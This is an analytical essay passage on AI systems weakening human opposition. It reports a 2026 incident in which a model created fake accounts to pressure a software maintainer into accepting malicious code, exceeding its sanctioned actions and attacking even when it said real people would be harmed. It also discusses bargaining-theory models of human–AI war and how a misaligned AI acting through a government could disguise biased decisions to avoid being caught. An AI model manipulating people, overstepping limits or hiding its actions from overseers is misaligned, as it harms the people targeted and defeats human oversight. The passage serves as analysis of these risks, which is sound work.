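In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer of a real software project into accepting malicious code the model had submitted. This was the most serious case in cybersecurity tests run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body (AISI, 2026). The incident caused no real-world harm.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. AISI had deliberately given it internet access, and the cybersecurity safeguards Anthropic uses for models on general release were off.

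Like a government-organised association, the fake accounts made a single actor look like many independent voices. But a government can also close down genuine associations, whereas the model could not stop real users from advising the maintainer to refuse. The model was also trying to complete a test, so the incident is not an example of an AI trying to weaken human opposition.

The model's behaviour in simulations makes the incident harder to dismiss as a misunderstanding. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of repeating the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Tests of models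 from other companies gave similar results.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* that newer models began the same attack far less often in Anthropic's replays. This is encouraging, but the replays cover one kind of attack and don't show how the newer models would behave if they had months to build relationships with the people they wanted to influence.

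### Bargaining with a growing power

An AI might also try to make a deal with its opponents. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* uses a standard theory of war to study conflict between humanity and AI systems with roughly human-level power. War destroys resources, so both sides should prefer a settlement that reflects their chances of winning. They may still fight if they disagree about those chances or can't trust each other to keep the agreement.

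Goldstein expects both problems to be severe. AI systems' abilities are hard to measure, and the two sides may interpret the same evidence differently. Those abilities may also grow quickly, which makes promises hard to believe.

Suppose humanity and an AI are dividing 100 units of resources. Each has an even chance of winning a war, and each would lose 10 units by fighting it. Each side then expects 40 from fighting, so an equal split is better for both. If the AI's chance of winning rises to 80 percent a year later, humanity can expect only 10 from fighting, and the AI can demand up to 90. Unless the AI can commit to the original split, humanity may prefer to fight while its chances are still even.

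African rulers faced the same difficulty when they considered bringing a rival group into government, and it would also affect an AI's attempts to divide its opponents. People who helped the AI early would have to expect it to need them less each year, so its promises of future rewards would be harder to believe. But its growth might also convince them that it was going to win, and some would join it out of fear, as Afghan officials did when they surrendered to the Taliban.

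Goldstein adds that enemies often limit a war by not attacking each other's cities or civilians. AI systems may have neither, so the two sides would have fewer obvious limits to agree on.

He suggests measuring AI abilities better, capping their growth and letting AI systems take part in democratic politics, perhaps as citizens. The last proposal would reverse the roles discussed so far, since humanity would be co-opting the AI by offering it a place in human institutions, in the hope that it would then have something to lose. Rulers make a similar bet when they admit opponents to parliament, but they can usually expel an opponent who breaks the agreement. Humanity might not be able to expel AI systems that had become stronger since they were admitted. If citizenship let AI systems hold office, it could also give them the legal authority that four of the nine tactics in the table require.

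### Acting through a state or company

An AI system could use every tactic in the table if it acted through a government. If a ministry let an AI decide which associations may register, for example, the police would enforce its decisions. Like a minister, the AI would have no police of its own but could use the state's coercive power, including against its own critics, for as long as officials followed its recommendations. A company could give it narrower powers, including the power to dismiss staff, close accounts and sue.

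Officials can take back power they have delegated to an AI system if they notice the problem and still know how to do the work themselves. A misaligned system therefore has a reason to make its recommendations look ordinary. For instance, it could reject a few critics' associations on technical grounds among thousands of sound decisions, much as China's courts convict some critics of ordinary offences.

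The people in charge may themselves want opponents weakened. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that persuasive AI could favour those who already have the most resources, such as governments, campaigns and large companies, though it could also help small charities and grassroots activists compete with richer rivals. They also suggest that the companies that build it could gain influence by deciding which positions a model will argue for. A ruler with such a system would not face the limits described above, because the ruler already has the police, the budget and the power to appoint. The record of long-serving rulers, who lost only about one election in ten, is therefore a better guide to what an AI could do for an autocrat than to what it could do alone.
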